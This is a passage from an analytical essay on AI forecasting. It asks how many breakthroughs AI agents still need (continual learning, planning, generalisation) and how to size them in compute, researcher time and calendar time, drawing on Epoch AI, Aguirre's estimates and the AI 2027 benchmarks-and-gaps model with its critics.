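Fixing agents that forget, plan badly and misjudge their own work might take three breakthroughs or only one. Hassabis listed six gaps but expected one or two breakthroughs, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected the missing abilities to arrive years apart. They disagree partly about whether the gaps are independent, and people use "independent" in at least three senses.

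Two gaps are independent in method if the technique that closes one does little for the other. They are independent in order if developers can close either while the other stays open. They are independent in timing if the date on which one closes tells you nothing about the date of the other. If T_A and T_B are the two dates, independence in timing means that for any t and u

P(T_A ≤ t and T_B ≤ u) = P(T_A ≤ t) × P(T_B ≤ u)

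An agent might fail to remember its first month at a company, or fail to spot damage in a photograph of a delivery. The likely remedies for these two gaps have little in common, and developers could find either one first. But both depend on chips, researchers and money from the same few companies, so a slump in AI investment would probably delay both.

Planning depends on prediction, because an agent can't compare plans well until it can predict roughly what each would lead to. In LeCun's design, the world model therefore has to work before the part that sets sub-goals can do much. The two may still need different methods. The number of breakthroughs depends only on whether the methods are independent, while order and timing affect when the last breakthrough arrives.

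### What continual learning would fix

A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025 was about independence in method. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post whose first title was "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", made five objections to the idea that bigger models will be enough:

1. Electricity and data centres limit how much further developers can scale.
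2. Models can't learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text.
3. Most skills have no large collection of examples to imitate.
4. AI needs too many examples to keep up with a changing situation.
5. Models generalise poorly, meaning that they do badly on anything far from their training data.

One commenter replied that all of these problems except the one with video had a single cause, which is that models have to learn everything beforehand from collected data instead of learning continually in each job. If that's right, one advance would answer four objections. The post's author disagreed, saying it wouldn't resolve any of them. Continual learning usually means training on a series of new tasks without getting worse at earlier ones, and a system could do that perfectly and still need thousands of examples of each task.

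AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows the difference between learning continually and learning quickly. It imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. If it had kept training during a tournament and forgotten nothing, it would have been learning continually, but its opponents would have changed tactics long before it adapted.

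The author is right about the usual definition, but the commenter meant something broader, closer to how a person learns a job. Psychotherapy, one of the post's examples, shows the difference between retaining experience and learning quickly from it. Hardly any recordings of sessions exist, mainly for privacy reasons. An agent that retained everything could gather its own experience by treating patients, but if a human trainee needs 1,000 sessions and the agent needs a thousand times as many, it would have to conduct a million sessions. An agent that learned as fast as the trainee but retained nothing would understand each patient quickly, then have to start again the next week. A competent therapist needs both abilities.

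Continual learning answers most of the objections only if the term includes learning from few examples. Defining it that broadly reduces the count to one, but makes that one advance bigger. The need for the broader definition also casts some doubt on Khoja and Hiscott's estimate of one standard breakthrough, since the memory tests behind it measure recall more than skill.

Generalisation is harder to reduce to another gap. A fast learner can get by with little of it when mistakes do little harm, but an agent can't sign ten bad leases to learn what a good one looks like. The limits on scaling, by contrast, would matter much less if models needed far fewer examples. If one advance could close several of these gaps, it is more likely to be learning from few examples than avoiding forgetting.

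The post overstates some of its case. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000, partly based on the claim that no LLM had produced a correct new idea in any field. OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. AlphaStar is also an old example, since frontier models generally need few actions in ARC-AGI-3 once they understand a game.

Those same models still learn slowly when training changes their weights, so "sample efficiency" probably covers several skills. One is picking up a game's rules from a record in the context, and another may be turning a few experiences into lasting judgement. People may also seem more efficient than they are, because a learner driver, for example, has already spent years watching roads and handling objects. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats data efficiency as a separate problem,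 but also points out that a good method for predicting video might give models concepts they could use elsewhere, such as red meaning stop.

### Where training on reasoning carried over

Reasoning models are a useful precedent because one advance was followed by faster progress in several areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best-fitting pattern was a jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models.

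This could have happened in two ways. Training on mathematics might have made models better at programming, or developers might have applied the same method to each subject separately. Either way, it took only one breakthrough. But an agent can be left alone to run a company only if its skills carry over to new situations, because developers can't train it beforehand on every one it will meet.

Experiments on smaller, open models test this directly. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Because those models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one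 on subjects that rely on knowledge and interpretation. Training on mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but not in law, finance and medicine. Training on the third group of subjects did improve performance in mathematics and programming.

That is a bad sign for a company's agent, because most of the practice that developers can check automatically is in mathematics and code, while work with contracts and customers seems closer to the looser subjects. But o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without being trained specifically for it, which is more encouraging. A much larger model may have more knowledge for better reasoning to draw on. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so the example isn't conclusive.

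Even the same training data can have opposite effects on two models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
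| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but only Qwen clearly improved at programming. In each model, either planning or tool use improved while the other got worse, and the one that improved differed between the models. An agent needs both abilities, so this is some evidence against treating "agency" as a single skill. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its programming scores further, but its tool use score fell to 20.6%.

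Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. It didn't only drop strategies, since about 13% of its answers used one that the original model hadn't tried on that question in 16 attempts. In their simplified theory, with a single training problem, the chance of choosing strategy z on a new task is

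q(z) ∝ q₀(z) × (p(z) / p₀(z))^c

Here p₀ and p are the chances of choosing z on the training problem before and after training, q₀ is the chance of choosing z on the new task before training, and c measures how similar the two tasks are for the model.

Suppose a model can either calculate an answer or look it up, and at first does each half the time, both on a training problem and on a new task. Training on mathematics then makes it calculate 90% of the time on the training problem. If c is one half, it will calculate 75% of the time on the new task and look the answer up 25% of the time. It will do better if the new task requires calculation and worse if the task requires looking up a supplier's current price, even though it still knows how to look up prices.

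Other studies agree that the effect depends on the pair of subjects. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model only on puzzles, and the share of hard olympiad problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Puzzles and proofs share little notation, so the model probably improved at something general, such as checking its work or abandoning a bad approach. But in *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four subjects improved performance in mathematics, while training on other subjects hardly helped with logic or puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse, which conflicts with the results of Hu and colleagues. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics training helped with every other subject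 tested, but no other subject helped much with database queries.

Tasks with many rounds of action are the closest to running a company, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that tool use learned in one subject carried over well to others when all the tools shared a standard interface. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one game at a time and found that skills carried over less, and less reliably, than they did with single-step tasks. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048 because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong for 2048.

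These studies are a weaker test of present methods than they seem. Researchers often train on one environment at a time because, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out, few are publicly available for agents. AI companies use far more, and a model that practises in thousands of environments can't rely on one default strategy. Still, the studies make it unlikely that a model will become good at running a company just by becoming good at mathematics.

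### One factor or several

Benchmark scores cover many more models than these experiments do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, which is not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

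Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. The second was only borderline significant. It separated models that were good at using computers and doing office tasks from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models were at one end and GPT-5 was at the other, which is why the component was named "Claudiness".

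Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately.

A little arithmetic shows how easily the contingent world could be mistaken for the deep one. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a part that rises with its release date and a part specific to that test. If σ_d is the spread in scores due to release dates and σ_s is the spread due to everything specific to a test, the correlation between the tests is

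r = σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_s²)

If σ_d is twice σ_s, r is 0.8. Two teams working on separate gaps, with different methods and no contact, would produce that correlation just by making steady progress over the same years. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its own correlations, since almost any benchmark ranks a model from 2025 above one from 2019.

Claudiness is a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general level would predict, but the two latest were within a point of their general level in mathematics. Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics, or general ability may have caught up, and the scores would look the same either way.

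Some studies find that the common factor is weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. A new factor seemed to separate searching deeply for an answer from recalling many facts. However, the 64% figure comes from four models, and with so few, the leading factor would often explain more than half the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

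*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) also included people's scores, which make a single scale hard to defend. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Four scales predicted held-out scores better than one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis produced these four scales only after its authors added assumptions about which people and models should do better.

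The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors and another that found one. Benchmarks can't reveal a factor for an ability that every model lacks, because scores that are all zero don't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A strong common factor among the abilities that models have is therefore weak evidence that the missing ones will arrive together.

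Running a company may also require a different combination of abilities than a benchmark does. In the four-scale model, a strong skill can make up for a weak one, but excellent planning would not make up for an agent forgetting its contracts. Progress on one factor could therefore do little to help the agent finish the job.

### Counting with Aguirre's percentages

Few people have put numbers on separate gaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre did so in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, a chapter of a 2025 essay that he based on systems from mid-2024. For each ability he gave three percentages: the chance that AI would reach human level by scaling up current techniques, by adding other known techniques, and by developing new ones. The row for reasoning adds up to 105, but these four add up to 100:

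| Ability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and memory | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Abstraction and recursion | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| World models | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Planning | 10 | 85 | 5 |

If the last column gives the chance that each gap needs a breakthrough, the expected number of such gaps is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.7. How the gaps are related doesn't change that sum, but it does change the chance that none, one or several of them need a breakthrough.

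If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that none needs a new technique is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 45%. If they are fully dependent, a single hidden fact about present methods decides all four. A random number between 0 and 100 can represent that fact, with each gap needing a new technique if the number is below the gap's percentage chance of needing one. If the number is 3, all four gaps need a new technique. If it is 25, only world models do, and if it is above 30, none does.

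| Gaps that need a new technique | If unrelated | If fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 70% |
| One | 41.0% | 10% |
| Two | 12.3% | 5% |
| Three | 1.4% | 10% |
| Four | under 0.1% | 5% |

The chance of needing at least one breakthrough is 55% if the gaps are unrelated and 30% if they are fully dependent. But full dependence raises the chance of needing at least two from 14% to 20%, and the chance of needing three or four about tenfold. Dependence makes it more likely both that no breakthrough is needed and that several are, because if present methods are good enough for one hard gap, they are probably good enough for the rest, but if they fail on one, they may fail on several. *Keep the Future Human* notes that progress on one ability usually comes with progress on others, so the true chances probably lie between the two columns.

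The table still counts gaps rather than breakthroughs. If one new technique would close every gap that needs one, at most one breakthrough is needed, and the expected number falls from 0.7 to 0.55 if the needs are unrelated and to 0.30 if they are fully dependent. Gaps with the same cause may still need different techniques, so a forecaster has to judge separately whether the gaps share a cause and whether one technique would close them all.

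Aguirre's middle column, which gives the chance of reaching human level through known techniques, matters even more. He puts that chance at 80% for learning and memory because methods for continual learning already exist, though nobody had built them into large models. Khoja and Hiscott would count making those methods work in large models as a breakthrough. If a quarter of the probability in the middle column depends on advances of that kind, the expected number of gaps that need a breakthrough rises from 0.7 to about 1.4.

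## How to estimate the size of each advance

An expected count of 0.7 or 1.4 breakthroughs treats them all as the same size, even though one might take a good team six months and another might take the whole field ten years. Forecasters have expressed size as a grade, compute, researchers' time and calendar time, and each measures something different.

Grades such as Khoja and Hiscott's measure how much an advance resembles one that people remember. They need no data, so they are sometimes all a forecaster can offer. But they are hard to add up, because they don't show how many standard breakthroughs equal a paradigm shift. A forecaster also has to grade a missing advance before knowing what it is.

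A forecaster can measure an advance's benefit in compute by asking how much larger a training run would have to be to perform as well without it. This puts very different inventions on one scale. But it doesn't measure difficulty, and a very useful invention may have been easy to find, as the basic agent loop, which takes hardly any code, illustrates.

Researcher time measures the work of finding an advance and making it practical. It's misleading if researchers are short of chips or can't share the work, since a hundred people usually can't do in a week what one person does in two years. It also depends on where the counting starts, and Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years, for example, leaves out everything before the first impressive result.

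Someone waiting for an agent wants to know how long each advance will take. But that depends on how fast research is going as well as how hard the advance is, so an estimate in calendar time goes out of date if money runs short or if AI takes over more of the research.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute measure has an exact definition. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The calculation has four steps:

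1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring the unimproved model up to p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The third step usually requires an assumption about how performance grows with compute. In one case, researchers trained a model to check mathematical solutions step by step instead of only by the final answer. This raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

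Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of 14 kinds of improvement from published results, without running their own experiments. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run, but some improvements needed more compute afterward, when the model was used. For example, one agent harness let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, even though GPT-4 had used roughly ten times the training compute. The harness used about 80 times as much compute to produce each answer.

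Those models are outdated, but the figures show how much the estimate depends on the test. Training a version of GPT-3 on human instructions and preferences was worth a factor of more than 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. A single figure for "continual learning" would be just as arbitrary, because it would depend on whether the agent was answering customers or setting prices.

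### When no amount of compute would do

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds s points to a score, and an advance adds d points. The compute-equivalent gain is then

G = 10^(d/s)

If an advance adds 20 points and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10, the advance is equivalent to using 100 times as much compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same advance is equivalent to using ten billion times as much. If more compute adds nothing, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. A very large multiple can therefore mean either that the advance is excellent or that extra compute barely raises scores on that test.

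Davidson and colleagues accept that the measure isn't meaningful when an improvement makes a previously impossible task possible. Their example is a harness that lets a model run programs or store memories, which no model can do by itself. They suggest comparing one agent with another in such cases. Learning on the job may be one of them. A bigger training run can't give a model information that a supplier will provide next March. Nor can it help the model remember that information in April if its weights are fixed and it keeps no notes.

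For a company's agent, researchers could compare an agent that keeps notes with one that also updates its weights, and estimate how much larger the first agent's model would have to be to match the second after six months. If larger models with notes keep getting better at the job, the missing ability can be measured as a finite amount of compute. If they stop improving, the field has to find a new method, and researchers can't use compute to estimate how long that will take. Finding one could still be easy, since connecting a model to a file store does something that no amount of training compute could do, and a programmer can set it up in an afternoon.

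### What past innovations were worth

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 7 to the transformer. Because such gains multiply, their sizes are compared by logarithm, and log 7 is about 20% of log 22,000. The transformer was therefore worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which is surprisingly little for the standard example of a paradigm shift.

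Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got a very different answer experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting the weights or for representing word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They quote a factor of 60 for the transformer from the same work by Ho and colleagues, so even the earlier estimate is uncertain.

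Most of the changes each gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time) to the transformer, multiplied to 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9, because the effects partly overlapped. Someone who estimates missing advances one by one and multiplies the results could overestimate their combined effect for the same reason.

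In one study, researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one. They extrapolated to a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and several hundred at 2023 levels.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
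| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352x | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The total still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or many small changes. The extrapolation is also very long, from models with millions of weights to training runs that cost millions of dollars. The study covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out RL and agent harnesses.

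If the result is roughly right, the size of an advance depends on how much compute it is used with. The annual figures in the study imply that each tenfold increase in compute made the transformer about 2.2 times as valuable relative to the LSTM. A researcher who tested the transformer with little compute could have mistaken it for a modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might do worse than its rivals at small scale and better at large scale. The method that agents lack could therefore already be published, but not yet tried with enough compute.

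A single invention can also look like years of steady engineering. The transformer's advantage increases with compute, which grew about fourfold a year, so the advantage kept growing after 2017 without any further invention. This is evidence against 80,000 Hours' claim that algorithmic gains come mostly from small, frequent inventions, since on these figures nearly three quarters of the measured gains came from one change of architecture.

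The same dependence on scale could make future advances less useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, AI would eventually stop improving, even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms. Real progress probably depends less strictly on compute, but a method discovered after the growth in compute slows might take longer to produce gains than the transformer did.

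### Turning a factor into years

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, an advance with a compute-equivalent gain of G saves

t = log G / log g

years of scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts g at about 5 for the largest models. An advance worth a factor of 10 then saves 1.4 years, and one worth 1,000 saves 4.3. The second figure is only three times the first because the gains are compounded.

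Improvement in algorithms is another possible yardstick, besides growth in compute. The same report gives a growth rate of two to six times a year for algorithmic efficiency, while the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) run from three to 60 times a year. The table shows how much the choice affects the estimated size of an advance.

| Yearly growth | Years saved by a 10x advance | By a 352x advance | By a 1,000x advance |
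|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (compute, after a slowdown) | 3.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 5x (compute, at the recent rate) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 15x (compute, with 3x from algorithms) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 300x (compute, with 60x from algorithms) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Using the lower two rows risks counting the same progress twice, because past breakthroughs produced much of the efficiency trend. The fivefold row is safer as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

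These numbers also allow a rough conversion between the grades. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. If a standard breakthrough is a tenfold gain and a paradigm shift is a 352-fold gain, one paradigm shift equals about two and a half standard breakthroughs, because successive gains multiply. The comparison is crude, since the two figures come from different tests and different scales.

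The time an advance saves can differ from the time it takes to find. But if more compute can bring the same ability, the time saved limits how long developers must wait for it. Suppose an advance is worth a tenfold increase in compute and researchers need five years to discover it. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the same performance without the advance after 1.4 years. A missing advance can delay agents for much longer than this only if compute is a poor substitute for it, as it may be for learning on the job.

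### Adding up the gaps in months

A forecaster can avoid the problem of substitution by estimating the time to close each gap directly. The best-known attempt is the "benchmarks-and-gaps" method in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which Lifland and Jurkovic wrote with the forecasting company FutureSearch as background research for the *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Using 5% of its compute, the company would have to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. People could still choose which research to do. This is a narrower job than running a company, but the same method would work for either.

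1. Choose a benchmark and estimate when AI will saturate it. The forecasters chose RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, and counted a score of 1.5 as saturation. They thought the best person could reach about that score in eight hours per task.
2. List what an agent at that level would still lack, as a series of milestones. Each one includes everything in the one before it and adds a difficulty, so an agent has to pass them in order.
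3. Estimate the time between milestones, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and give a range with an 80% chance of containing the right answer. For most gaps the forecasters used a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range.
4. Have a computer draw a length for each gap at random, add the lengths and repeat this thousands of times. The draws are correlated, because if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too.
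5. Shorten the result to allow for AI that speeds up research. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress about 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. The speed-up grows gradually as the agents get closer to that point.
6. Adjust for slower growth in compute and research staff from about 2028, and for the lead that companies' internal models have over the ones they release.

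The table gives each forecaster's median in months, with the 80% range in brackets. The totals are simple sums of the medians.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
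| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date from the method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

Summing the medians understates the average time the gaps would take, because the distributions have long upper tails. Lifland's estimate for the last gap has a median of 5.5 months but a mean of about 13. The resulting dates are also very uncertain. His 80% range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

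FutureSearch's forecasters expected agents to master month-long tasks slightly sooner than the others did, but disagreed with them about nearly everything after that. The row on vague instructions matters most for broad goals, and Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, called it the biggest disagreement. He argued that if a software task takes a person six months, training an AI to do it can hardly take much less, because people need about that long to produce examples or check the results.

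Jurkovic based his lower figure partly on METR's data. Among tasks longer than an hour, the best models of early 2025 did about as well on messy ones as models seven months older had done on tidy ones. For shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months. He thought an agent that could handle very long projects would already have closed about half of the gap. This is real evidence, but even METR's messy tasks come with a way to score them, so it may not apply much to a goal as vague as "build a profitable company".

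The first row now allows an early test of the forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic's median requirement for that milestone was a horizon of about 89 hours at 80% reliability. 80,000 Hours put the actual figure at three hours in September 2026. Getting from three hours to 89 takes 4.9 doublings. At four months each, that would take until about spring 2028, and the other gaps come after that. Jurkovic's median of 2027 therefore looks too early unless progress speeds up a lot, while the FutureSearch date is still quite plausible.

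### What critics found in the model

A computational physicist who went through the code found that the simulation hardly used the best data in the forecast. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve predicted saturation in 2026. But the simulation used ranges of dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement, and these differed a good deal from the curve. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. Without that assumption, scores appeared to have nearly stopped rising.

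The critic also objected to how time horizons grew in many of the simulations, where each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite. If the first takes T months, they all take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This matters less for benchmarks-and-gaps than for the forecasters' simpler model, which extrapolates the horizon much further. But the critic found that the assumed speed-up from AI research mattered a lot in both models. Removing it made Lifland's median about four years later, a longer delay than the combined medians of every gap after the first.

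The forecasters paid the critic a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They defended using judgement because nobody has data on several of the most important factors. That seems right as far as it goes, since leaving the gap for vague instructions out of a model amounts to assuming that it takes no time to close. But the critic was right that the simulation could make informed guesses look like measurements. Nobody can check an estimate of how long future agents will take to learn something that no current agent can do.

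By then Lifland had replaced the simple speed-up formula. In his May 2025 revision, he calculated research effort from the number of researchers, the help they get from AI and the compute for experiments. To allow for ideas becoming harder to find, he assumed that each doubling of the total effort so far brings the same amount of progress. His median forecast moved from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. The new formula accounted for about eight months of the delay, which is longer than his median estimate for any gap except the first.

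A different critic objected to the list of gaps itself, arguing that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had been much further from the real job than RE-Bench was, but agreed that chess was a warning, because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well.

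### Starting from the task instead

Erdil proposed a method that doesn't require a list. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he argued that extrapolation works well for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do a little, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

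For a task that AI can't do yet, Erdil starts from the fact that a human brain can. The following should therefore be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- 10¹⁵ operations a second while the network is running, roughly what the brain performs.
- 10²⁴ operations for training, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
- As much training data as a person takes in over that time.
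- A learning algorithm that takes far less than 10⁴⁵ operations to discover, his upper limit on the useful computation that could have taken place during evolution.

Developers can already meet all of these conditions for most tasks, except for the algorithm. Erdil then asks how much computation it will take to find. He assumes that the answer is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between what the field has used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and evolution's 10⁴⁵. He expected the field's total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the total so far is 10ˢ, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is

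P = 3 / (45 − s)

When s is 30, this is 20%, which he halves to 10% because the model may be wrong. When s is 26, the lowest value he considers, it is 16% before halving. He thinks the true chance is higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute than a brain does.

This approach is useful because it doesn't require knowing what is missing. The brain can run a company, so the search for an algorithm as good as the brain's covers memory, planning and any gaps nobody has identified. But because it groups all these gaps together, it can't show how many breakthroughs are needed or whether a particular one would be enough.

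The probability also depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to defend. Evolution's 10⁴⁵ operations is a very loose upper limit, and researchers don't search by trying algorithms at random. If the limit were 10³⁵, the same formula would give 60% before halving. The formula also counts all the compute spent on AI so far as part of the search, though most of that went into training and running models whose design people had already chosen. Erdil's number is useful mainly as a reminder that an ability can arrive before there is any trend to extrapolate.

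### Gaps nobody has noticed

An estimator who uses a list of gaps can add an allowance for gaps that aren't on it. The last gap in the *AI 2027* table is such an allowance, and it makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

A little arithmetic shows what those percentages assume. Suppose that closing a gap reveals a new one of the same size with probability q, and that the new one may reveal another in turn. Each gap on the list then stands for

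1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

gaps in all. The forecasters' allowances correspond to values of q between 9% and 20%. If q were a half, Lifland's 37 months of named gaps would become 74 instead of 42.5. Nobody has measured q, but new gaps have appeared so often as old ones closed that it is probably higher than they assumed.

Comparing different people's lists is another option. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they saw only once or twice, and a standard formula puts the number of missed species at

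f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of gaps that appear on only one list, and f₂ is the number that appear on exactly two. Together, the lists from the Mechanize founders, Hassabis, LeCun, Khoja and Hiscott, and Cotra name seven gaps. Only one gap appears on a single list and only one on exactly two, so the formula gives an estimate of half a gap missing from all the lists. But it assumes that the lists are independent, which they aren't. All the lists also omit agents' excessive trust in strangers, which researchers noticed only when they let agents trade.

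The most reliable way to allow for gaps nobody has identified is to measure agents on whole jobs, where those gaps still lower the score. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google is a start. Time horizons were between three and 41 times as long on benchmarks as on real work, depending on the correction for how people measure task length. If horizons double every four months, agents would need between about seven and 21 months to make up the difference.

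Excluding the gaps for horizon and for cost and speed, the medians in the *AI 2027* table add up to 11 months for Jurkovic, 18 for Lifland and 48 for FutureSearch. The measured range fits the two lower estimates better. But that range depends on horizons on real work doubling every four months, which Naam's figures don't support. Year-long jobs may also expose gaps that tasks of a few minutes can't, and estimators can measure those gaps only by giving agents longer jobs.

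## From a count of advances to a date

A forecaster who knew how many advances were missing and how long each should take still couldn't get a date just by adding up the times, because researchers can look for several advances at once and AI may take over some of the search. *AI 2027* could add up the gaps between its milestones because each milestone included the one before it.

### Three advances at three years each

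Suppose each missing advance takes three years to find on average, and the chance of finding it next month is always the same, however long people have already looked. (Ord made the same assumption about agents' failures in his half-life model.) The chance that one advance arrives within t years is then

p = 1 − e^(−t/3)

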